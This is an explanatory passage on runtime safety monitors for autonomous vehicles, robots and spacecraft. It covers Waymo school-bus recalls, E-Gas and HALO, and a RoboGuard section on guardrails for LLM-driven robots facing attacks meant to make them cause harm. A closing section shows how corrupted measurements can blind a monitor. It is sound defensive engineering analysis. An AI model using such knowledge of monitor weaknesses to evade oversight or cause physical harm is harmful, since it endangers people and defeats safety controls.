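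Cruise changed the software so that the car would remain stationary in such a crash. That was right for this case, but it would be a poor rule for all crashes, because a car stopped on a railway crossing needs to move.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

In US states such as Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

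NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The driving software had long included features to keep the car from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, it could classify a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and drive the car on to get out of the way. The rule against obstructing buses was reasonable in itself, but a change in another part of the software made it apply in the wrong situation.

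Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour and no collisions. It installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and filed a recall covering 3,067 driving systems on 10 December. According to the filing, the sensors for detecting and avoiding people "remained fully functional" while the cars drove past the buses. This reduced the danger to children, but a check of component health would therefore have found nothing wrong.

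The table shows each safeguard's likely report in the two cases. The entries are inferences from the published accounts, except for the choice to pull over, which Cruise's filing describes.

| Safeguard | Cruise car, after its first stop | Waymo car, passing a bus in autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdog | No fault, since the software was still running and steering the car | No fault, since the sensors and software were working |
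| Envelope based on distances | No violation, if the software wasn't tracking the person under the car as an obstacle | No violation, if the car kept its distance from the bus and from everyone it detected |
| Mode controller | "Side collision: pull over" | "Normal driving: give way to a priority vehicle" |

The fix did not end the violations. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one on 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop,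 and there was no crash.

Here the car stopped and sent the right query, but a person supplied the wrong value of c. If the car's software treated that answer as final, as the sequence of events suggests, then even a correct rule about school buses would have produced the same result.

NHTSA is still assessing whether the fix was adequate. It began a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, most of them after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. That is encouraging, but citations undercount violations. The first event Waymo identified, in which a car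 slowed to 5 mph and then drove on, didn't lead to a citation.

### Staying within the design domain

One way to check the context is to test each condition in the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), such as whether the rain is below a certain rate or the road is of an approved type. If a test fails, the vehicle can slow down, take another route or stop. An ODD monitor checks whether the estimated context ĉ is one for which someone has validated the current limits, but it doesn't calculate the safe set.

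Waymo used a restriction of this kind after one of its empty cars came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The software could slow the car and then drive it into the water. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, and every affected car had the changes by the end of that day (NHTSA, 2026).

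Limiting trips by weather is quick to do because the car doesn't have to judge the depth of water. But weather is only a proxy for flooding, so the limit cancels safe trips on rainy days when the roads have drained well, and it doesn't keep the car out of water from a burst main on a sunny day.

An ODD monitor also misses hazards inside the domain. The January school-bus incident happened in daylight and clear weather, on a dry street with a 35 mph limit, so such a monitor would almost certainly have reported normal conditions. It can miss road closures too, because a closed lane can have the same surface, width and speed limit as an open one. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems that could enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving (NHTSA, 2026). On 30 November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some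 had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In these situations a road crew or police officer has changed the rule in force, and the car has to recognise that from cones or a raised hand.

Designers could add "school bus with its stop arm out" and "lane closed" to the list of conditions. The monitor would then need perception software to recognise them reliably, an ability the driving software also needs.

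### Unfamiliar and unsafe inputs

Another kind of monitor checks for inputs unlike those the perception software learned from. A common design compares a new image with the training images, or compares the neural network's internal response to the new image with its responses to the training images. It scores how unusual the image is and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The designers don't have to list every strange thing the machine might encounter.

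Ferreira and colleagues distinguish several ways in which an input can be unfamiliar, because they call for different responses:

| Kind of input | Example | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty: an object from no category the network knows | A dog, for a network trained without a category for dogs | A response that doesn't depend on identifying the object, such as stopping |
| Covariate shift: familiar content that looks different | Fog, darkness or a faulty camera | Removing noise, or switching to another sensor |
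| Semantic shift: a known object with unusual features or in an unusual position | An overturned truck, or people in winter coats when the training images came from summer | Detecting features that stay the same, such as faces |
| Adversarial input: a deliberate change meant to fool the network | Black lines painted on the road to imitate a lane | A specific defence against such attacks |

Unfamiliar inputs aren't always dangerous, and familiar ones aren't always safe. For example, suppose a robot processes 10,000 images, of which 200 are unfamiliar. The perception software gets 40 of the unfamiliar images wrong, along with 1% of the 9,800 familiar ones, or 98. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar images flags 90% of them and 2% of the familiar ones, whether or not the software got them right. It therefore catches 36 errors on unfamiliar images and about 2 on familiar ones, which is 38 of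 the 138 errors, or 28%. Of the 376 images it flags, the software got 338 right.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose judging a monitor by its effect on the whole system instead. They use three measures, each averaged over the conditions in which the system will work:

- Safety gain is the safety of the system with the monitor minus its safety without it.
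- Residual hazard is the safety the system would have with perfect perception minus its safety with the monitor.
- Availability cost is how much of its mission the system loses because of the monitor.

If each undetected error loses one unit of safety and each needless alarm loses one unit of useful work, the monitor in the example has a safety gain of 38/10,000 = 0.0038, a residual hazard of 0.0100 and an availability cost of 0.0338. The safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor, which is 0.0138 here.

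Real errors vary in how dangerous they are. Failing to detect a pedestrian on the pavement usually matters less than missing one in the road. A false alarm can also be dangerous, for instance if it makes a car brake hard on a motorway, so the safety gain can be negative. The designers have to express these judgements as numbers before they can calculate anything, and others can then dispute the numbers. The results apply only to one perception model in one set of conditions.

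An unfamiliarity monitor would probably not have flagged the school buses, because stopped yellow buses are common on American streets. According to Waymo, the error came from how the software interpreted the encounter.

### Performance estimates for each situation

Even when conditions are familiar, perception software may work much better in some of them than in others. *CUBICS* divides the ODD into situations, such as "foggy, dawn or dusk", and keeps a separate record of successes and failures for each. With r successes and s failures in a situation, it calculates

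belief = r/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2), expected success rate = belief + ½ × uncertainty

The 2 acts like two imaginary observations, one success and one failure, so with no data the estimated probability of success is 50% and the uncertainty is 1.

The researchers tested an object detector on images from a large collection of driving videos, counting how many of the people in the images it found:

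| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

These rates count every labelled person in single images, including small and distant ones, so they don't mean that a car would miss a third of the pedestrians it met. But the pooled figure doesn't show the poor result in fog. With only 22 cases, the true rate in fog could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%. In the most extreme example, there was only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. A plain average would give a success rate of 0%, while CUBICS gives 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, which is too high to tell how well the detector works in those conditions.

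A supervisory controller could use these estimates to select slow mode in fog. Engineers could also use them to decide where to collect more data, or to forbid driving in conditions where the detector does badly.

The method needs to know which situation each observation belongs to. When this is unclear, it splits the evidence, so if the software judges fog to be 80% likely, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for fog and 0.2 to the count for clear weather. This helps if the probabilities are right. But if a faulty classifier labels a tenth of the clear daytime cases as fog, the record for fog gains 276 successes and 148 failures, and its expected success rate rises from 25% to 63%. The paper concludes that such mistakes mainly blur the differences between situations and don't produce falsely precise estimates. By its own formula, however, they would make the estimate for a rare situation falsely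 precise, reducing its uncertainty from 0.083 to about 0.004.

Splitting conditions more finely also leaves less evidence for each situation. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 situations, so the 24,650 people in the test would average 24 per situation, about as many as there were in the fog. The calculation also gives old evidence the same weight as new, so it would be slow to reveal a detector that was getting worse. A situation that nobody listed has no record, and the overall estimate leaves it out because it averages only over the listed situations.

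### Rules grounded by a language model

A language model can help with the fire exit, because a general rule such as "don't block exits" has to become something a robot can check in a particular building. RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues introduced in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), does this in two stages for robots whose plans come from a language model:

1. A separate, trusted language model receives the general safety rules and a map of the robot's surroundings with labelled objects and places. It works out what each rule means here and writes the result in temporal logic. "Don't block exits" might become "never stop in zone 4".
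2. A conventional algorithm compares the proposed plan with these formulas. If they conflict, it looks for a plan that obeys the safety formulas and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original.

RoboGuard's trusted model never receives the user's instructions, which makes it harder for a malicious user to make it ignore a rule. In tests with attacks designed to make the robot do harm, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%.

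Such protection matters more as fewer layers separate language models from the motors. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 issued low-level robot commands directly in evaluations during 2026.

The second stage gives a firm guarantee, but only for the formulas it receives. If the map doesn't show that zone 4 contains an exit, the first stage can't write the rule. The first stage could also translate a rule wrongly, and the second stage wouldn't detect a wrong zone number in the formula. The tests measured resistance to harmful instructions, which is a different problem from a robot stopping in front of an exit because a box fell in its way. That robot's plan may have been harmless when RoboGuard approved it.

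### When the context changes before the command arrives

A plan can also go out of date between the decision and the action. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assembly station where a language model decides to restart a conveyor. The decision takes about a second, and the command may then wait for an operator's confirmation. Meanwhile, another operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The command is still well formed, but the conditions it was meant for have changed.

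Their remedy is to attach the assumptions to the command. Each command carries the time of the decision, how long the decision stays valid, and conditions such as "the line is running" and "the gripper is open". Software between the planner and the machine checks that the decision is still valid and the conditions hold, both when the command arrives and just before passing it to the machine.

A safeguard needs to check the conditions as well as the command's age, because an operator can pause the line a millisecond after the decision. In tests where a pause came before the release, a safeguard that checked only age let through every outdated restart command. The safeguards that also checked the conditions blocked every outdated command and no valid ones.

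The second check can still come too early, because it usually reads a copy of the line's status, and the line can change after the copy is made or while the command is on its way. In the experiments, such checks missed pauses that came from a few milliseconds to more than 100 milliseconds after the command was submitted. Only a check inside the controller that maintains the line's status, run in the same cycle that starts the conveyor, caught these pauses.

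The controller can check the line's status in two ways. An interlock tests whether the line is running now. With a version-conditional command, the controller tests whether the status has changed since the software last checked the command. The controller keeps a counter that goes up with every change of status. If the counter was at 41 during that check, the command is marked 41. If the line then pauses and restarts, the counter reaches 43 and the controller refuses the command.

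| Last check | Operator pauses the line just before the command takes effect | Operator pauses the line and starts it again |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions, tested on a copy of the status | May run the command | Runs the command |
| Interlock in the controller | Refuses | Runs the command |
| Version-conditional command | Refuses | Refuses |

Whether to refuse the command in the last column is a policy decision. The line is running again, so the command may be harmless, but the jam may have changed what is on the conveyor.

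The counter must count only changes to facts that matter to the command. Suppose it counts every sensor update in the factory, that these arrive at random times at an average of 100 a second, and that 20 milliseconds pass between the two checks. The chance that an update arrives between the checks and blocks a valid command is 1 − e^(−100 × 0.02), or about 86%. If the counter counts only changes to the line's status, which happen every ten minutes on average, the chance falls to about 1 in 30,000.

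Stop commands skip these checks, because a failed condition or a lost connection should never prevent a stop. This is a sensible default, even though stopping isn't always safe, as in the fire exit example.

D'Agati and colleagues claim only that their system establishes that the stated conditions still hold, which is weaker than physical safety. When a planner left out the condition about the line, the system released its command after every pause. An operator can make a condition compulsory for a type of command, but someone has to think of it first. A recheck might not have helped the Waymo car in January either. If it had relied on the remote worker's answer, it would have confirmed the same mistake.

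### A satellite that missed its target and stayed safe

A performance monitor estimates whether the controller is about to perform badly. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, tested one with data from a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard cubes. A neural network chose where the satellite should point and had to keep a sensor within 30° of a target direction and at least 45° from the Sun.

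The team calls its monitor an "AI watchdog", but it has no heartbeat timer. It is a statistical model that relates activity inside the neural network to the probability of meeting both pointing requirements. The team fitted it to simulations on the ground and then evaluated it on the flight data:

| Time in the test | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 900 s | The predicted performance began to fall |
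| About 1,250 s | The sensor was no longer within 30° of the target |
| Throughout | The sensor stayed at least 45° from the Sun |

The monitor's prediction fell almost six minutes before the satellite missed its requirement. In an operational system, that could leave time to warn an operator or reschedule an observation. A conventional watchdog would not have raised an alarm, because the network was running and producing commands.

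But the network was right to turn the sensor away to protect it as the Sun moved closer to the target direction. The sensor can be within 30° of the target and at least 45° from the Sun only if the target and the Sun are at least 15° apart. When they are closer, no controller can meet both requirements, and a good one gives up the target. The monitor's score combined the two requirements, so a falling score could mean either a harmless loss of pointing or a dangerous turn towards the Sun. Separate predictions would be more useful to a supervisory controller, which might accept a loss of pointing but should respond to a turn towards the Sun.

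The monitor also scored how unusual the situation was compared with the simulations. The score correctly stayed low, because the simulations had included similar cases. A monitor that checked only for unfamiliar inputs would therefore not have warned that the satellite was about to miss its target.

One flight test can't show how often the monitor would raise false alarms or miss a real decline. It also provides little evidence about runtime assurance. The team's framework includes a safety filter, but the paper leaves analysis of the filter's performance to future work, so the Sun limit may have held because the neural network had learned to stay within it.

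## How two vehicle designs combine the checks

Engineers who combine several of these safeguards in one vehicle have to decide which safeguard handles which fault and what the vehicle does next. Two published designs make these choices very differently. E-Gas, a monitoring concept for engine controllers, relies on a driver who can still steer and brake, while HALO runs on a full-size racing car with nobody in it.

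### The three levels of E-Gas

In older cars, a cable ran from the accelerator pedal to the throttle. Once carmakers replaced the cable with electronics, a software error could open the throttle while the driver's foot was off the pedal. *Sichere Software im Antriebsstrang* (Drenkhahn, 2017) describes how the German carmakers Volkswagen, Audi, Daimler, BMW and Porsche responded by agreeing with their suppliers on a common monitoring concept, first released in 2002.

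Fully duplicated systems are too expensive for cars, according to Drenkhahn, and most cars don't need them. If the engine cuts out, the driver can usually roll to the side of the road and brake mechanically. The controller therefore has to detect dangerous errors reliably and have a reliable way to switch off. Designers normally put a controller and its monitor on separate processors. E-Gas is a cheaper variant with three levels:

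1. Level 1 runs the engine. It reads the pedal, calculates the torque (the turning force the engine should produce) and sets the throttle and fuel. It also tests its own sensors and actuators.
2. Level 2 checks level 1's result. It works out how much torque the inputs justify and compares this with what the engine is producing.
3. Level 3 checks the computer on which levels 1 and 2 run. A separate unit sends it questions, as a question-and-answer watchdog does, and can cut power to the actuators by itself.

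*EGAS Architecture Concept*, an engineer's summary of the standard, classes this design as a single working channel with diagnostics. Levels 2 and 3 can limit level 1 or shut it off, but they can't perform its function. AUTOSAR's standard doesn't include E-Gas but can accommodate it. AUTOSAR lets the monitoring software read the raw input signals directly, so level 2 doesn't have to rely on values that level 1 may have processed incorrectly.

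### Three faults in an engine controller

If the processor freezes with the throttle half open, level 2 freezes too, because it runs on the same processor. When the separate unit gets no answer to its next question, it cuts power to the throttle motor, and a spring closes the throttle. Level 3 also has to detect when only level 2 has stopped, because the car would then drive normally but without protection against the next error in level 1.

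Now suppose the processor runs on time, but a bug makes level 1 request 180 Nm (newton-metres) of torque when the pedal position calls for 60 Nm. Level 3 detects no computer fault. Level 2 separately calculates 60 Nm, adds a margin of, say, 20 Nm for normal variation, and detects that 180 Nm exceeds the resulting limit of 80 Nm. If the error lasts 0.3 seconds, level 2 limits the torque.

In a 1,500 kg car with an overall gear ratio of 8 and wheels of 0.3 m radius, the extra 120 Nm adds about 2.1 m/s² of acceleration. The car gains roughly 0.6 m/s before level 2 responds, which most drivers could correct. An error of 19 Nm adds about 0.3 m/s². This error stays within the margin, so level 2 never responds, but the driver can cancel it by easing off the pedal.

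In the third case, every calculation is right. The cruise control requests 100 Nm while the lane ahead is full of stationary cars. Under the E-Gas guidelines, the control unit that sends a request is responsible for its content, and the engine controller checks only that the message arrived intact and up to date. Level 1 produces 100 Nm, level 2 confirms that this matches the inputs, and level 3 gets correct answers, so the car accelerates towards the queue.

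This division of work is sensible because an engine controller has no camera. But it leaves the cruise control and the driver to check the traffic, and none of the three levels verifies that either has done so.

### When less torque is the safe answer

E-Gas treats a loss of engine power as a much smaller danger than an excess. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding level. Hazards that need only ordinary quality management get the grade QM. *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019) rates unintended acceleration as ASIL B, and rates missing acceleration, unintended deceleration and missing deceleration as QM.

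The grade depends on how often the situation arises, how serious the harm could be and how well the driver can control it. Drenkhahn gives an example of each: driving on a country road, which happens often; a life-threatening accident; and a driver who can keep control by braking. Under ISO 26262, that combination gives ASIL B. If nobody can control the car, the same frequency and severity give ASIL D.

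The driver also matters when the car fails to accelerate. Suppose a car at 25 m/s is overtaking a lorry at 20 m/s and needs to gain another 40 m when level 3 cuts the power. If the car slows by 0.5 m/s every second, it gains only 25 m before it slows to the lorry's speed, so the driver has to brake and pull back in behind the lorry. A driver who is paying attention can do this, but the example shows that it is not obvious that less torque is always safe.

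The guidelines are designed to avoid unnecessary shutdowns. Level 2 first treats an error as an "assumed defect", then as a "confirmed defect" once it has lasted long enough. Each stage has its own response, and the guidelines allow the engine to be stopped only when no other controllable response is available. A return to normal operation must not be abrupt.

The guidelines also require the car to test its shutoff paths in every driving cycle. Otherwise, a broken shutoff path could go unnoticed until the engine controller malfunctioned. Drenkhahn suggests triggering the external watchdog on purpose to check whether it cuts the power.

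Engineers have since considered using the three levels in other machines. *Development and Comparison of Monitoring Functions for Electric Vehicles* (2013) discusses E-Gas alongside ISO 26262, and Texas Instruments (2023) recommends E-Gas for other systems if it suits their timing, environment and means of diagnosis. dSPACE builds a three-layer version into controllers for prototype cars, including autonomous ones. This helps catch computer faults during test drives, but a driverless car can't safely shut off its only steering computer. *EGAS Architecture Concept* describes the design as suitable up to ASIL B and notes that autonomous driving increases the demand for systems that keep working after a fault.

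### A racing car with nobody in it

In the Indy Autonomous Challenge, university teams race cars that differ only in their software and can reach 175 mph (78 m/s). A team can stop its car by radio from the pits but may not drive it during a race. Race control also sends the car electronic flags. A red flag means stop, a yellow one limits the speed to 65 mph on the track, and a purple one shuts off the engine.

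Harder, Kulkarni and Behl (2025), in *HALO*, describe the safety software on the University of Virginia's car. The rules forbid changes to the hardware, and the car has too few sensors for a majority vote among them, so the team had to handle faults in software. It sorted them into three classes and rated each one:

| Fault class | Example | Probability | Severity | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
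| Node health | The steering program crashes | Remote: unlikely more than once a season | Critical: a crash is likely without immediate action | Major |
| Data health | The satellite position is late or inaccurate | Probable: at least once a week | Marginal: less safety, but no immediate risk of a crash | Major |
| Behavioural safety | The car merges too close in front of an opponent | Frequent: every time the car is on the track | Critical | High |

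A node is one of the programs that make up the car's software, and node health is another name for component liveness. A watchdog covers node health faults, which are the rarest of the three classes because the team usually finds such bugs in simulation. Behavioural faults get the worst rating because they are common and dangerous. During an overtake, for example, the perception software may stop detecting the other car every few seconds. The ratings are the team's judgements about its own car, and the order might be different for a delivery robot with less thoroughly tested software.

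### An algorithm for each class

The monitor checks node health like an ordinary watchdog, stopping the car if a program's latest heartbeat is older than a set threshold. Heartbeats can also carry a counter that shows when some have gone missing. For example, if number 44 arrives right after number 41, two are missing.

For data health, the software tests each reading before using it:

1. If the value is outside its allowed range, discard it.
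2. If the sensor's own estimate of its error is above a threshold, discard it.
3. Otherwise, pass the value to the main program.

HALO also measures how long ago data last arrived, because a program that discards every new reading is left with an old one. When a sensor doesn't estimate its own error, the monitor can look for sudden jumps or compare the reading with another sensor's.

For behavioural safety, HALO checks whether the car obeys the flags and how far it is from an opponent after overtaking. The flag algorithm compares each new flag with the previous one and sends a new target speed only if the colour has changed. If it kept sending the green-flag speed, it would keep overriding any other safety program that was trying to slow the car. However, it sends each speed only once, and the team lists lost messages among its data faults. If a yellow-flag speed were lost, the car would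 continue at its old speed until the next change of flag, unless the messaging software resent the message.

After overtaking, the car must be at least 30 m ahead before it merges back to the inside line. A single distance reading could be wrong, so HALO keeps the latest k readings and allows the merge only if at least n of them exceed 30 m.

If k = 10, n = 8 and each reading has an independent 10% chance of falsely showing a safe gap, the chance that a given window is wrong is about 1 in 2.7 million. But false readings, like late heartbeats, can come in runs, for instance if the perception software keeps mistaking a shadow or a barrier for the opponent. At 20 readings a second, an error that lasts 0.4 seconds is enough to produce eight false readings.

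### Where the thresholds come from

Each limit in HALO's Graceful Stop program, which brings the car to a controlled stop, is a compromise between stopping too often and driving too far without information:

| What the program checks | Limit | Distance at 40 m/s | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the last race-flag data | 25 s | 1,000 m | Long enough to cross parts of the track where the flag system has no signal |
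| Time since the last heartbeat from the pits | 10 s | 400 m | Long enough to cross gaps in the team's radio network |
| Time since the last satellite position | 0.5 s | 20 m | The farthest the team felt safe driving on an estimated position |
| Reported error of the satellite position | 35 cm | Not applicable | With a larger error, the car could hit a wall or be in the wrong lane while overtaking |

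The car can drive a full kilometre without flags, but the team can still stop it from the pits. If both radio links fail at the same time, the 10-second limit expires first and the car begins to stop after 400 m.

The team chose the half-second limit for a typical racing speed of 40 m/s, at which the car covers 20 m in that time, a distance the team considered safe. At the top speed of 78 m/s, the car would cover 39 m. Setting the limit to 20 m divided by the current speed would keep the distance constant, and the limit at top speed would then be about a quarter of a second.

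The 35 cm limit applies to the standard deviation that the satellite receiver reports, not to the actual error. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the receiver reports 35 cm, the position is more than 70 cm out along a given axis about 5% of the time. The check also depends on the reported figure being accurate, so a receiver that is a metre out but reports a standard deviation of 1 cm passes.

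### Stopping without a spin

HALO's emergency stop locks the brakes and shuts off the engine. At high speed, locked wheels can lose grip and the car can spin, so the team treats this as a last resort. A graceful stop sets the target speed to zero and lets the speed controller brake gradually. Braking at a moderate 5 m/s², a car travelling at 40 m/s takes 8 seconds and 160 m to stop.

The stop is latched. The speed controller ignores other target speeds until it has received no stop signal for 5 seconds, so a brief return of the satellite signal doesn't start the car moving again.

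A graceful stop needs several working programs. The Node Health Monitor, which receives the heartbeats, therefore has a different response for each failure:

| Program that has failed | Response |
|---|---|
| Steering | Ask the Graceful Stop program to stop the car |
| Graceful Stop | Send a target speed of zero directly to the speed controller |
| Speed controller | Send a moderate brake command to the program that passes commands to the actuators |
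| The program that passes commands to the actuators | None in software, so people have to shut off the engine with a purple flag or from the pits |

The protection in the first row is limited because HALO has no backup steering program. If the steering program stops running in a bend, the car has to slow down over 160 m without new steering commands.

The car can keep driving after some failures. If the program that selects the best position estimate dies, the Node Health Monitor takes over and forwards the satellite positions. If the lidar data stop, the monitor alerts the operator in the pits, who decides whether the car may continue, since it may be safe to do so when no other car is on the track.

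### What happened on the track

Harder and colleagues report one example of each fault class from their recorded runs at Indianapolis and Las Vegas.

In the data-health example, the car was using a position estimate that combined satellite readings with motion sensors and wheel speed. This estimate updated 100 times a second, against 20 for the satellite readings alone. HALO rejects the combined estimate when its standard deviation exceeds 35 cm (a variance of 0.1225 m²). The standard deviation rose to about 35.2 cm (0.12385 m²), while the satellite receiver reported less than 1 cm, so HALO switched to the satellite positions. At 40 m/s, the car then travelled 2 m between updates instead of 40 cm, so it also had to slow down.

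In the node-health example, the program that selects the position estimate crashed first. The Node Health Monitor waited half a second in case the heartbeat was late, then began to supply satellite positions itself. Later the program that produced those positions also crashed. The monitor then had no position to pass on, so it ordered a graceful stop.

The third example was an overtake. The perception software missed the opponent several times while it was still ahead, and several times wrongly placed it a safe distance behind. A car that acted on any single reading would have merged too early. HALO waited until the readings settled, with the opponent about 53 m behind. That was well beyond the required 30 m, so the car lost some time by waiting, which matters in a race.

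Each mechanism worked at least once on a real car in these examples, but they don't show how often HALO stops the car needlessly or misses a fault. The team had little track time and says it couldn't test each part rigorously.

### Who detects, who decides and who acts

| | E-Gas | HALO |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Level 2 checks the torque, and a separate unit checks the computer | Software monitors check heartbeats, data, flags and the gap after overtaking |
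| Decision | Levels 2 and 3 can each order a response without the other | The monitor that finds a fault usually also chooses the response |
| Response | Less torque, or no power at all | Another data source, a lower speed, a delayed merge or a stop |
| What people do | Steer, brake and judge the traffic | Watch from the pits, decide whether to continue without lidar, and shut off the engine if software can't stop the car |

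HALO has more kinds of response because stopping a racing car is itself risky. But it has no real counterpart to level 2 of E-Gas. The only checks the team describes for steering and acceleration commands are limits on their size. The maximum steering angle falls from 24° at 35 mph to 10° at 100 mph. If a bug at 100 mph produces 8° when the path requires 2°, the command is within the limit and passes. The operator could still notice from the car's radio data that it was leaving its path, and stop it. A program that recalculated the steering angle from the path and position, as level 2 recalculates torque, could respond sooner.

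HALO's perception software has even fewer checks. The car looks for opponents by grouping lidar points, running a neural network and using radar. The team's tables class errors in all three outputs as behavioural-safety faults, the class with the worst rating, but assign no monitor to any of them. The first monitor in the chain checks the combined estimate of the opponent's position. It can reject readings that flicker, but it has nothing to check if all three methods miss a stationary car.

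Wheel speed has no monitor either, although the speed controller depends on it. If the reading is 10% too low, a car set to hold 65 mph under a yellow flag travels at 72 mph.

Neither design checks whether its own response suits the traffic. When the lidar fails, HALO leaves it to the operator to consider whether other cars are nearby. After half a second without a satellite position, the racing car begins a graceful stop whether or not anyone is behind it. Suppose it does this just after merging 30 m in front of an opponent, with both cars travelling at 40 m/s. An opponent that brakes equally hard must react within 30/40 = 0.75 seconds to avoid a collision.

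## When safeguards fail together or conflict

A second safeguard helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose two monitors on the warehouse robot each miss one hazard in 1,000. If their misses are independent, they jointly miss one hazard in a million. Now suppose 5% of each monitor's misses have a cause that defeats both, such as dirt on a laser scanner they share. With p for each monitor's miss rate and β for the shared fraction, the joint miss rate is

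βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The probability that both monitors fail is then 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about one in 20,000, roughly 50 times the rate for independent monitors. Adding a third monitor with the same weakness would barely change the result. Cutting the fraction of failures they share from 5% to 1% would lower the probability to about one in 91,000.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical AI systems, points out that different sensors may still share clocks, calibration, processors, power supplies or training data. The warehouse robot's safeguards could share several weaknesses:

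| Shared cause | Example | What it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Dirt hides a pallet from the laser scanner | The planner and the runtime assurance |
| Clock | The computer's clock runs at half speed | The watchdog, which now waits 0.4 s instead of 0.2 s, and any check for old data |
| Power | One fuse feeds two computers | The planner and the monitor that should stop the robot |
| Map | The map leaves out a new fire exit | The planner and the rule against stopping in front of exits |
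| Design assumption | Everyone assumes the brakes reach 2 m/s² | The runtime assurance and the speed limit for slow mode |

Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault in one of them. If one scanner measures 6 m and the other 1 m, the robot should slow down or stop. If it averaged the readings instead, it would get 3.5 m and drive on. But the comparison can't detect a shared calibration error that makes both readings wrong by the same amount.

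Monitors that share no components can still fail together, because some situations are hard for all of them to interpret. Suppose 1% of hazards are hard, and each of two monitors misses 9% of the hard ones and one in 10,000 of the rest. Each monitor then misses about one hazard in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both miss about 0.01 × 0.09² of all hazards, or one in 12,000.

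Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, question whether separately developed perception systems fail independently. They ask whether any training set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels, as in the Cruise case, and they see no feasible way to confirm independence by testing. To show with 95% confidence that two monitors jointly miss fewer than one hazard in a million, engineers would need to observe about 3 million hazards without a joint miss. A robot that meets ten hazards a day would take about 820 years to collect them.

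### When the measurements are corrupt

Runtime assurance depends on measurements to decide when to switch to the backup controller. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) examines when a monitor can still evaluate its switching condition if some of those measurements are false.

Suppose several rangefinders on the warehouse robot point at the same obstacle, and up to q of them may give arbitrary readings. With two rangefinders and q = 1, the monitor cannot identify the false reading if one is 6 m and the other is 1 m. A third reading of 6 m shows that the 1 m reading is false. If q = 2, readings of 6, 6, 1 and 1 m are ambiguous again, so the robot needs a fifth rangefinder. In general, the measurements must still determine the distance when any 2q of them are missing.

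Al-Eryani proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a monitor that interrupts the primary controller only after the system has left its normal range. The measurements need to determine only the part of the state that affects safety. The proof assumes a linear model, noise-free measurements, an immediate switch and a fixed set of corrupted channels. For the condition to be necessary, the untrusted controller must also be able to push the system into the unsafe state that the false readings hide.

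The same reasoning applies to accidental faults, because a corrupted channel may report anything. But q has to include every channel that one cause can corrupt. If two of the robot's three rangefinders share a processor, one fault in it can corrupt both, so three rangefinders are too few.

The experiment simulated a mobile phone network with six cells in a ring, where a learned controller managed the load on each cell. Six measurement channels came from phones, which an attacker could control, and two came from trusted counters inside the base stations. This arrangement tolerates one corrupted channel, but the attack corrupted two. A load deviation above 1 meant overload.

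| Monitor | Largest load deviation | When the backup took over |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts one explanation of the readings, which the attacker can choose | 52.9 | Never |
| Fits a single estimate to all the readings | 0.77 | Step 14 |
| Switches when the readings are ambiguous | 0.23 | Step 5 |
| Switches when any possible explanation is too close to the limit | 0.58 | Step 13 |
| Does the same, but with an out-of-date estimate | 18.5 | Step 18 |

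When the load passed the limit at step 16, the estimate from the monitor in the top row was 65 times too small. The monitor that fitted a single estimate avoided overload in this attack but might not in others. The monitor in the fourth row is safe as long as the true state is among the explanations it considers. An attacker can still force it to switch at any time by pushing the system close enough to the limit, which reduces availability.

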